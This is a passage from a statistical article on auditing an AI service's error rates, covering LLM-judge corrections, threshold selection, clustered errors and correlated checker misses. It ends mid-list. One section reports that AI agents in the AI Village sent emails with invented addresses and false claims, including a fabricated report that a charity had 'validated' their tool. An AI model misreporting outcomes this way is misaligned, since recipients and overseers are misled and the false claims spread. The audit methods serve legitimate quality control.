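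The paper acknowledges that the approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggests Clopper-Pearson bounds as a remedy. One of its examples shows that a small calibration set can lead the test to approve a model that exceeds the error limit. A small language model misclassified 41% of a set of tweets, against a limit of 30%. In a calibration set of 25 tweets, the checker flagged all eight of the model's mistakes and nine of its 17 correct answers, which gave an estimated sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of 53%. The shifted limit was therefore 67%, and the pass mark was about 46%. The checker flagged 44.7% of the large set, which was below the pass mark, so the test approved the model.

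These figures can't all be right, because a checker that flags 53% of correct answers and 100% of mistakes must flag at least 53% of the whole set. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives an error rate of −17%, from which the analysts should have seen that the calibration had failed. The test also treated the 100% sensitivity as certain, since s(1 − s) is zero when s is 1, but eight catches out of eight are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 69%. Auditors should therefore calculate the corrected rate before they accept a pass, and reject the calibration if the rate is clearly negative. The service would fail this check whenever it passed the test with 2,000 calibration labels, because the pass mark is below the estimated false-positive rate.

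The auditors can get a true finite-sample bound by calculating an exact bound for each of F, f and s at 98.3% confidence and putting the least favourable values into the correction. The chance that any of the three bounds is wrong is then at most 5%. If the checker flags 40 of 2,000 sound messages and catches 90 of 100 errors, the upper bound on the service's error rate is about 0.9%, or 9,000 errors a month. This bound is valid but of little use for a limit of 1,000.

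### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the checker's count without estimating its sensitivity or false-positive rate. People label a random sample. The auditors calculate how much the checker overstated the error rate in that sample and subtract that amount from the flagged share of the whole batch.

For example, suppose that the checker flags 2.088% of the whole batch and 60 messages in a random sample of 2,995, and that people find 3 errors in the sample. The checker overstates the sample's error rate by 57/2,995, or 1.903 percentage points, so the PPI estimate for the batch is 2.088% − 1.903% = 0.185%. The human labels alone give an estimate of 0.100%. The PPI estimate is further from the truth because the sample contains a slightly smaller share of flagged messages than the batch.

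A refined version, PPI++, gives the checker less weight when it is less informative:

estimate = error rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share of the batch − flagged share of the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the checker. The auditors choose λ to minimise the variance. For the service, the best λ is about 0.04, so the estimate in the example is 0.104%, almost the same as without the checker.

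Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible for yes-or-no labels. They tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. With about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, the average 90% interval for a model's win rate was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, on a scale of 0 to 100.

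Chen and colleagues' simulations cover rates from 10% to 90%, but the methods compare differently when errors are rare. Their variance formulas give how many random human labels the service would need with each method to match the precision of 2,995 labels used alone. The figures assume a true rate of 0.1% and unlimited checker verdicts.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels without a checker | 2,995 |
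| PPI++ | about 2,880 |
| PPI | about 59,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen | about 76,000 |

PPI and Rogan-Gladen give much worse estimates than ignoring the checker, because they add noise from its 20,000 false alarms to an estimate of 1,000 errors. PPI++ avoids this by giving the checker almost no weight, so it needs only 4% fewer labels than ignoring the checker.

Lee and colleagues studied when human labels are more useful for calibrating an automated judge than for grading the test answers directly. If half the answers are correct, calibration is the better use only when the judge is right more than about 85% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. For the service, their formula requires the checker to be right on about 99.9% of sound messages and 99.9%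 of errors.

Dorner and colleagues proved that this limit is general. If a checker is no more accurate than the system it judges, no correction can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. For example, at a 0.1% error rate, a checker no more accurate than the service gives at least 1,000 wrong verdicts a month. In the best case, it catches all 1,000 errors and also flags 1,000 sound messages. The squared correlation between flags and errors is then almost exactly one half. PPI++ can remove that share of the variance and therefore save that share of the labels. The service's checker gives about 20,000 wrong verdicts a month, so its squared correlation is only 0.04.

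This limit is a problem for evaluating the newest and most accurate models, since a better judge may not exist. But checking a message against its file can be easier than writing it, so a checker may be more accurate than the model that wrote the message. The theorem also concerns labels for randomly chosen messages. When the service's checker instead helps decide which messages people read, as in the stratified sampling described earlier, it saves about four fifths of the labels.

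### When the checker's error rates change

Lee and colleagues favour Rogan-Gladen despite its higher variance, because it still works if the error rate has changed since calibration. It requires only that the checker flag sound messages and errors at the same rates as it did during calibration. In a simulation with a true accuracy of 50%, they varied the accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, while PPI and the other corrections they compared did not.

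Suppose the service's managers calibrate in a month with a 0.1% error rate, and a faulty update then raises the rate to 1%. The flagged share rises from 2.088% to 2.880%, and Rogan-Gladen gives (2.880% − 2%) / 88% = 1%. PPI++ with last month's labels and weight gives only 0.13%, because that weight makes the estimate depend very little on the checker's flags. Auditors who use PPI++ therefore need fresh labels from the batch they are judging.

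The flagged share is also a good alarm. A rise of 0.79 points is about ten standard errors for a single day's 33,000 messages, so the managers would see the faulty update within a day. They would not know from the alarm whether the service had become worse or the checker had started to flag more sound messages. People could usually settle this by reading a few hundred flagged messages, because if the service had become worse, flagged messages would be wrong far more often than before.

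A checker can be more accurate on one model's outputs than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. He measured each checker's accuracy with Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus false-positive rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, one checker had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's.

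Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology, but this judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan-Gladen with one calibration shared by both models put it 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The correction made the error worse because it divides by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which magnifies any mismatch between the calibration and the model. With a separate calibration for each model, the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

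Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a correction. He considers favourable values necessary but not sufficient for that trust. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was compatible with zero, but Gemma still came out clearly behind under the shared calibration.

J can be even more misleading when errors are rare. The service's checker has a J of 0.88, far higher than any in Fiedler's biology test. But if a new template raises its false-positive rate from 2.0% to 2.1%, J barely changes, while the corrected error rate more than doubles, from 0.10% to 0.21%. Managers should compare any plausible change in the false-positive rate with the limit rate.

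### Oumi's check on 25 overviews

Oumi's audit of Google's AI Overviews used two automated judges, and people checked their verdicts by hand on 25 overviews. Even if a judge had matched the human verdict on all 25, the upper bound on that judge's error rate would still be 11%. The audit reported that 91% of overviews had a correct answer, but with that error rate the true share could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

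The evidence for unsupported claims is stronger because the reported rate is so high. Oumi's figures imply that 61% of overviews were either incorrect or not fully supported. Suppose that 15 of the 25 hand-checked overviews were in this group, 10 were not, and the judges classified all of them correctly. The judges' sensitivity could still be as low as 82% and their false-positive rate as high as 26%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with each of these values in turn gives true rates of 74% and 47%. So a perfect score on 25 overviews would show that the problem was common, but not whether it affected half of overviews or three quarters. A check of this size would be far too small for a product with an error rate of 0.1%.

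How to interpret the reported rise in accuracy from 85% to 91% also depends on whether GPT-5 judged the answers of both Gemini models equally well. If it did, its mistakes would shrink the measured difference, and the true improvement would be larger than 6 points. If it was more lenient towards the newer model's style, there may have been less improvement or none. Twenty-five overviews can't rule this out, and Fiedler's biology results show that such differences between models can reverse a comparison.

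### Choosing which messages to hold back

The service can also use its checker to hold back suspicious messages until a person has read them. Many checkers give each message a score, such as the probability that it contains an ungrounded claim. The managers must choose the score above which the service holds a message. A lower cut-off catches more errors but delays more messages.

For this purpose, the managers need to know the error rate among released messages, not the checker's sensitivity or false-positive rate. People label a random sample of messages without seeing the scores. For any cut-off, the sampled messages that score below it are a random sample of those the service would release, so the exact binomial bound applies to them. To show that fewer than 1% of released messages contain an error, the managers need 299 released messages in the sample if none contains an error, 473 if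 one does, or 628 if two do.

In an invented example, people label 1,000 messages and find 20 with minor errors. The managers consider five cut-offs on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Hold messages scoring above | Released | Errors released | Upper bound, 95% | Upper bound, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 0 | 0.50% | 0.76% |
| 20 | 750 | 1 | 0.63% | 0.88% |
| 30 | 850 | 3 | 0.91% | 1.18% |
| 50 | 930 | 6 | 1.27% | 1.56% |
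| 100 (hold none) | 1,000 | 20 | 2.89% | 3.29% |

The managers tried five cut-offs and would have picked whichever passing one released the most, so with the 95% bounds the chance of picking a bad one could be as high as 5 × 5% = 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by the number of cut-offs, which here means using the 99% bounds. This lowers the highest passing cut-off from 30 to 20.

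With ten cut-offs, the correction less than doubles the required sample of released messages. For a 1% limit, the sample rises from 299 to 528 if it contains no errors, from 473 to 740 if it contains one, and from 628 to 924 if it contains two. For the 0.1% limit on major errors, it rises from 2,995 to 5,296 if it contains no major errors.

*Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), generalises this approach. For each possible setting of a system, it uses labelled data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and it corrects for the number of tests. One version fixes the order of the tests in advance, so the risk does not have to be divided among them. The managers would start with the strictest cut-off, test it at the full 5% risk, and move to the next one only if it passes. In the example, the cut-offs 10, 20 and 30 pass at 95% and 50 fails, so they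 can use 30.

This is safe because the managers can choose a bad cut-off only if the first bad one in the order passes the test, which happens at most 5% of the time. They have to fix the order before seeing the labels and start with a cut-off that releases at least 299 messages from the sample, since a cut-off that releases fewer can't pass even if all of them are clean.

### Removing claims and declining to judge

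The service could delete the doubtful claims and send the rest of the message, instead of holding all of it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) developed a method for this in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. For each labelled answer, they find how strict the cut-off for deleting claims must be for all the remaining claims to be correct. They then choose a cut-off strict enough for the desired share of those answers. On open questions and mathematics problems, they could promise that 80% to 90% of answers would be fully correct while keeping most of the text. In a message about someone's case, however, the deleted claim may be the payment date that the person needs.

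The conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over messages. Guaranteeing an average error rate of at most 0.1% requires 999 labelled messages and the strictest cut-off that any of them needs. That is a third of the 2,995 messages in a hand audit, but the guarantee is weaker because the chance that the managers' particular cut-off has a true error rate above 0.1% can be as high as 0.999^999, or 37%. Learn then Test limits this chance to 5%.

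*FactTest* (Nie and colleagues, 2024) instead controls the share of wrong answers that the service releases. It sets the cut-off using the scores of answers known to be wrong. If the service wanted 95% confidence that it releases at most 10% of its errors, it would need at least 29 labelled errors, because 0.9^29 is 4.7%. At an error rate of 0.1%, finding 29 errors by random sampling takes about 29,000 labels.

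A judge can also decline to give a verdict. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let a language model judge factual answers in two stages. If its uncertainty is below a first cut-off, its verdict stands. Otherwise it searches the web and judges again, abstaining if its uncertainty is then above a second cut-off. They choose both cut-offs on labelled answers, using the Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives.

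They tested four judges on 2,000 questions from each of four public question sets, and report that the method kept to its target error rate while giving many more verdicts than either stage alone. With a permitted error rate of 20%, the largest judge settled about 45% of the TriviaQA questions without a search. Their proof covers a pair of cut-offs fixed in advance, but the main procedure searches many pairs and keeps the one that gives the most verdicts, so they also report a version with a Bonferroni correction. If each cut-off can take 1,000 values, there are a million pairs, and the correction raises the minimum number of accepted verdicts needed for a 20% limit, when none is mistaken, from 14 to 76.

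When errors are rare, a low share of wrong verdicts is as misleading as a low elusion rate, because a checker that approved every message would be wrong in only 0.1% of its verdicts. The managers should set their limit on the error rate among the messages that the checker approves, and compare that rate with the error rate before checking.

### What the average hides, and drift

A bound on the average error rate of released messages can hold even when one group has a high error rate. If the checker performs poorly in one language, the managers need a separate labelled sample for that language and perhaps a separate cut-off.

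The bound also depends on future messages resembling the labelled ones. In the invented example, out of every 1,000 messages, a cut-off of 30 held back 17 of the 20 with errors and 133 sound ones. Suppose a model update makes ungrounded claims read more naturally, and the checker holds back only 10 of the 20. The service then releases 857 messages with 10 errors, a rate of 1.2%, above the limit. The share of messages held back falls only from 15.0% to 14.3%, so a manager watching that share might conclude that the service had improved slightly.

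The service can cause the same problem itself by having the model rewrite each held message until the checker passes it. The released messages then no longer resemble those in the calibration sample, which passed on the first draft. Files that often lead to errors get many attempts, and eventually the checker misses an error and passes the message. The managers should either send held messages to people or calibrate on the final output, including rewrites.

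They should also choose the cut-off again after any change that starts a new batch or any change to the checker. Between changes, people can read a random sample of each month's released messages, chosen without regard to their scores. The labels they assign remain valid evidence about that month's released messages even if the checker has stopped working.

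## When errors occur in groups

The AI Village is an online project in which AI agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work on goals that the organisers set. The goal from 20 to 31 October 2025 was to reduce poverty, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). The agents built a tool to check whether people are eligible for benefits, and the four Claude models among them emailed charities to promote it. They also emailed games journalists about a puzzle game. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that they tried to send about 300 emails within two weeks and that most contained factual errors. Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

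The charity Heifer International replied to two of the agents and turned both down, although AI Digest counted no replies in its summary of the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 falsely told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool while declining it, and this claim spread through dozens of emails. Claude Opus 4.1 had noted its own rejection in the memory file included in every prompt it received. The file also contained Sonnet's claim, and Opus later wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

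An auditor who found the Heifer claim in 20 emails would have found a single mistake repeated 20 times. Clean emails can also occur in groups. Tekofsky writes that the agents sent about five to ten emails about the puzzle game before departing from the facts, though Sonnet 4.5 did so at once. A check of the first few emails from the other agents might have found no errors.

Errors in the invented service have similar shared causes. A wrong sentence in a template appears in every message that uses the template. An outdated list of office hours misleads everyone whose message draws on it, and a new model version can misread a whole type of file.

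### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how strongly errors bunch together. Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, define it as

ρ = σ² / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the overall error rate and σ² is the variance of the error rates of the individual groups. If every template has the same error rate, ρ is 0. If each template's messages are either all wrong or all sound, ρ is 1. In between, ρ has a simple meaning when errors are rare. If one message from a template is an error, the chance that another message from the same template is also an error is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.1% and ρ = 0.3, that chance is about 30%, or 300 times the overall rate.

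Suppose the auditors read m messages from each template they choose. If the messages were independent, the variance of the number of errors per template would be m × p(1 − p). Correlation adds ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of messages. Dividing the total by the independent variance gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective number of independent messages.

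Suppose the service has 5,000 templates and uses each for 200 messages a month. The auditors have to learn the rules behind each template they check, so to save time they choose about 150 templates at random and read 20 messages from each, 2,995 in all. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. If all the messages are clean, they count as about 447 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.67%.

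Reading more messages from the same templates would hardly help. As m grows, the effective number approaches the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 150 / 0.3 = 500.

Real tests of language models show correlations this strong. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. It reports a ρ of 0.258 and a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, built about 45 questions from each of its rules. Its ρ was about 0.9, and its thousands of questions gave as much information as about 130 independent ones. For a model that answered 75% correctly, accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

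### Sounder bounds for a clean sample

The 0.67% is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of the number of errors, and the variance alone doesn't determine the chance of finding none. Kaur calls putting the effective number into a binomial formula a "first-order heuristic" and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. In this model, each template has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and the number of errors among its messages is binomial. The parameters of the beta distribution are

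a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

and the chance that all m messages from a template are clean is

[b × (b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)] / [(a + b) × (a + b + 1) × … × (a + b + m − 1)]

At p = 0.35%, a is 0.0082 and b is 2.325, so the probability that 20 messages from one template are all clean is 98.0%. The probability that this happens for all 150 templates is 0.980^150, or about 5%. The upper bound is therefore 0.35%, about half the bound calculated from the design effect.

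The same ρ can also arise if most templates never cause errors and a few faulty ones cause errors in about 30% of their messages. The auditors would almost certainly notice a faulty template after reading 20 of its messages, but they might not choose one. Because they found no errors in 150 templates, they can rule out a share of faulty templates above 2%. The upper bound on the message error rate is therefore about 30% of 2%, or 0.60%. No other pattern with ρ = 0.3 gives a higher bound in this example.

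The auditors don't need to assume a value of ρ if they treat the template as the unit. In the worst case, each template's messages are all right or all wrong, so 20 clean messages from the same template provide no more evidence than one.

| How the auditors treat 2,995 clean messages from 150 templates | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| As independent | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.3 | 0.35% |
| A few faulty templates, ρ = 0.3 | 0.60% |
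| Effective number of 447 | 0.67% |
| Template as the unit, any ρ | 2.0% |

The best solution is to read one message from each of 2,995 templates. With m = 1 the design effect is 1, so the bound returns to 0.1% for the same number of messages. The only drawback is that auditors no longer save time by reading similar messages together.

Hund and colleagues compared models for vaccination and nutrition surveys and found that the choice of distribution made little difference to the risks of a wrong decision. Their finding doesn't apply to the service, because the conditions they surveyed affected at least 5% of people and the service's errors are rarer. When errors are rare and a sample contains none, the beta-binomial model and the faulty-template model give quite different bounds.

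### Choosing a value for the correlation

*The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* (Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues, 2013) uses the beta-binomial model to design acceptance plans for records in Rwanda, where community health workers recorded how many young children lived in each household. The plan had to accept an area if 5% of its records were wrong and reject it if 25% were, with at most a 10% risk of error in each case. If errors are independent, this takes 20 households. With a within-cluster correlation of ρ = 0.1, several plans meet both limits.

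| Health workers sampled | Households per worker | Households in all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 2 | 68 | 136 |

Visiting fewer workers can still be cheaper when travel between villages is expensive, but it is riskier if the auditors have underestimated ρ. In simulations with a true ρ of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the risk of accepting a bad area was 13.7% with four workers and 10.7% with nine.

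If a sample contains no errors, auditors can't use it to correct a wrong assumption about ρ, the correlation between errors in the same group, because they can't estimate ρ from it. Even when Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues could estimate ρ, four workers were too few for an accurate estimate. In areas where 5% of records were wrong and the true ρ was 0.1, the average estimate was only 0.036.

The service's auditors could estimate ρ from errors found in earlier months. For each error in a random sample, they would read 20 more messages from the same template and record the share that are wrong. The average of these shares estimates ρ because, when errors are rare, ρ is nearly the chance that a second message from a template is wrong if the first one is.

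They should make this estimate separately for each kind of message they compare. Otherwise, a difference between the kinds looks like correlation within templates. In one comparison of prompts in different languages, *Who Gets Named* found a design effect of 3.83 within the compared groups, but 5.35 when it pooled them.

### Clustered standard errors in model evaluations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this correction to tests of language models. Many such tests ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages. Miller's clustered standard error doesn't require a value for ρ, because it adds up the correlation in the results:

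SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. On the reading test DROP, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring this ratio gives a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

Miller recommends reporting the number of groups along with the number of questions. He also warns against counting repeated answers to one question as independent. For the service, running 100 files 30 times each doesn't produce 3,000 independent messages.

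Clustered standard errors need many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, gives about 50 as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that Miller's intervals are unreliable for small tests and favours a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate. Clustered standard errors also fail in an audit of rare errors if every message is clean, because every difference from the average is then zero, and so is the standard error.

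Later work uses mixed models, which estimate the variation between and within groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that a simple mixed model assumes the same correlation pattern in every group, while Miller's formula does not. If the two give different answers, some groups probably have much stronger correlations than others. For the service, that could mean a few templates cause most of the errors.

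### This batch and the process behind it

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider interval because it includes the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that two models may differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider population of questions.

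An audit has the same two targets, the error rate of this month's batch and the error rate of the process that will also write next month's messages.

When auditors estimate something about the batch, grouping matters only if they sample by group. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) show in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that correlation within groups does not by itself justify adjusting the standard error. They simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 groups and drew 1% of the units completely at random to estimate an effect that differed between groups. The ordinary standard error was correct, and the clustered one was 25 times as large. The adjustment is necessary when researchers first sample some of the groups and then sample units within them, because they never see the other groups.

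Suppose five of the service's 5,000 templates are faulty, and every message made from them contains an error. The batch then contains 1,000 errors, exactly the limit for major errors. A simple random sample of 2,995 messages misses them all 5% of the time, just as it would if the errors were scattered. But if the auditors choose 150 templates at random and read 20 messages from each, they miss all five faulty templates 86% of the time (0.97^5).

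When the aim is to judge the process, even a perfect random sample of one month's messages is a sample of only one month. Suppose a fault occurs in 1% of months and makes 100,000 messages wrong, and the service makes no other major errors. The long-run average is 1,000 errors a month, again exactly the limit. In a month with the fault, 10% of messages are wrong, and a random sample of 30 would contain at least one error 96% of the time, but in the other 99% of months a sample would contain no major errors.

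After 12 clean months, the auditors can put an upper bound on the monthly probability of such a fault:

1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22%

The average could therefore be as high as 22,000 errors a month. Pooling twelve clean samples of 9,151 messages as if they were independent draws from the process would give a bound of 0.003%, or about 27 errors a month. That figure is valid for the year's messages, but it is almost useless for estimating the chance of a fault next month. To bring the bound on the monthly probability below 1%, the auditors would need 299 clean months, or almost 25 years, and the service would have to stay the same throughout.

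A month may be the wrong unit. If such faults arise only when the supplier updates the model, and there were three updates in the year, the auditors have only three observations. The upper bound on the probability of a fault per update is then 63%.

In August 2025, an error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the error affected about 0.8% of requests at first, and that a change to how the company distributed its traffic on 29 August increased the share. InfoQ (2025) reports that it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. These percentages aren't error rates, because a misrouted request didn't necessarily get a wrong answer. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, points out that the routing was "sticky", so affected sessions kept going to the wrong servers. The failures were therefore grouped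 by user as well as by time, and many other users noticed nothing. An auditor who sampled only in early August could not have predicted the peak on 31 August.

### Limits stated as averages

An average limit of 1,000 major errors a month permits either 1,000 every month or 100,000 in one month out of a hundred and none in the others. Three people can correct 1,000 errors in a month, but correcting 100,000 in that time would take about 300. The service doesn't have that many people, so many recipients would miss their payments or deadlines before the errors were corrected.

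The managers therefore need a separate limit on the size of a single failure, like HSE's criterion for disasters at industrial sites. The service can't show from a few years of audits that such a failure is rare enough, but it can make the failure smaller.

If the auditors spread the monthly sample evenly, they read about 300 messages a day. With 10% of messages wrong, they would find about 30 errors on the first day. If the managers stop the service that evening, the fault will have produced about 3,300 wrong messages instead of 100,000, and the long-run average falls from 1,000 errors a month to 33. Even if the fault occurred in 22% of months, the average would be about 740, which is within the limit.

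Auditing a daily sample works for faults that affect many messages at once. A fault that causes errors in 0.5% of messages would add only one or two errors to each day's sample, and the auditors might need several days to distinguish it from chance. A fault in a template used for only 200 messages could last all month without appearing in the sample. Releasing each change to a small share of recipients before the rest limits the damage from both kinds of fault.

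### Sampling across templates, sources and recipients

A simple random sample of messages is enough for the monthly decision, but it would miss some templates. If the messages come from 5,000 templates, a sample of 9,151 would miss about 16% of them. Covering every template by reading two messages from each would take 10,000 messages.

If some templates produce many more messages than others, the auditors have to weight the results, as with any unequal selection. If they choose only some of the templates, they can instead make each template's chance of selection proportional to its number of messages and read the same number of messages from each chosen template. Every message then has the same chance of entering the sample.

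The service should record which template, prompt, model version and source passages went into each message. When auditors find an ungrounded claim, they can then look for other messages with the same cause. In the AI Village, after someone found one false email, a search for "Heifer" would have turned up dozens. Auditors should leave these extra errors out of the count for the acceptance plan, because they didn't come from the random sample.

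Auditors can also read the shared source material. A list of office hours used in 40,000 messages takes a few minutes to check, and a mistake in it could put the whole month over the error limit. Reading more messages wouldn't reveal the mistake, because auditors checking for grounding assume the sources are correct.

To learn how many people receive an error in a year, the auditors should sample people and read every message each person received that year. If 299 randomly chosen people received no major errors, the auditors can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of recipients received one. At 50 messages each, that means reading 14,950 messages, or about 500 hours of work.

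Such a sample can still miss a small group with many errors, such as the 1,000 people with two surnames who each received 12 wrong messages a year in the earlier example. They are 0.4% of the 240,000 recipients, and a sample of 299 people would include none of them 29% of the time. The monthly sample of messages is more likely to lead to them if auditors who find an error then read that recipient's other 49 messages from the year. For someone in this group, those 49 messages would contain 11 more errors, compared with an average of 0.05 if errors were spread evenly over all recipients.

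## When several checks miss the same errors

A shared cause can produce many errors at once, and it can also make several checks miss the same error. Suppose the invented service adds a second automated checker, each checker misses 10% of errors, and people read every message that either one flags. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the share of errors that get past both checkers only if the second does as well on the errors that the first one missed as on all the others. In that case, 1% of errors get past both, or 10 of the 1,000 major errors in a month.

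### Joint miss rates

The phi coefficient, φ, measures how closely two checkers' misses go together. It is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no outcomes, so it is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same errors. If each checker misses a share q of errors, the share that both miss is

q² + φ × q(1 − q)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average φ of 0.39 between language models on a related task. With q = 10% and φ = 0.39, the formula gives 1% + 3.5% = 4.5%, so 45 errors a month get past both checkers instead of 10. The second checker misses 45% of the errors that the first one misses.

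The second checker is still useful, because it reduces the missed errors from 100 to 45. But if it also flags 2% of sound messages, people may have to read almost 40,000 false alarms a month instead of 20,000.

With three or more checkers, the correlation between pairs no longer determines how many errors they all miss. The last two columns below assume that each checker misses 10% of errors and that each pair has a φ of 0.39. In the "graded" column, errors range smoothly from easy to hard to detect, following a beta distribution like the one used for templates. In the "blind spot" column, every checker misses the same 4.2% of errors, and each independently misses 6.1% of the rest.

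| Checkers | Missed by all, of 1,000 errors: independent | Graded | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 1 | 27 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 14 | 42 |
| 9 | 0.000001 | 6 | 42 |

A manager who has tested only two checkers can't tell which of these columns applies. If the last column applies, a third checker of the same kind adds almost nothing.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

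Software engineers argued about this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports new interest in it because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. Supporters predicted very high reliability, which depended on the versions failing independently.

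*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on one million simulated cases and compared its results with those of a trusted version.

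Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

Programs also failed together when the students who wrote them had taken different classes. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect about two joint failures, but there were 325. When failures are rare, even a weak correlation greatly increases the number of joint failures. The φ for this pair is only 0.22, which would be considered reassuringly low in most statistical work.

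Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Forgetting this caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

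Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process that isolates the teams from each other and requires their products to differ. He and his colleagues also pointed to their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

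In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that this study could not test whether programs fail independently, because it counted faults without publishing failure rates. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

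Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence. But nobody had run a controlled comparison of the two ways of working, so Avizienis could still have been right that a stricter process makes joint failures rarer. Knight and Leveson also warned against generalising from one small program, and did not claim that N-version programming fails. In their data, a single version failed in 0.07% of tests on average, and a vote among three versions failed in 0.004%. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed in about 0.0001%.

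### Some errors are hard for everyone

The students did not communicate about the project, but their programs still failed on some of the same inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already proposed that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for anyone who attempts the problem.

The argument carries over directly to checkers. Let θ be the probability that a checker misses a particular error. Two checkers developed separately both miss that error with probability θ². To get the joint miss rate for all errors, the auditors average θ², and the average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance:

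P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the miss rates, and the second is the increase due to uneven difficulty. The second term is zero only if every error is equally hard to catch.

Suppose nine in ten of the service's errors are easy to catch, and a checker misses 4% of them. The rest are hard to catch, and a checker misses 64% of those.

- One checker misses 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 64% = 10% of errors.
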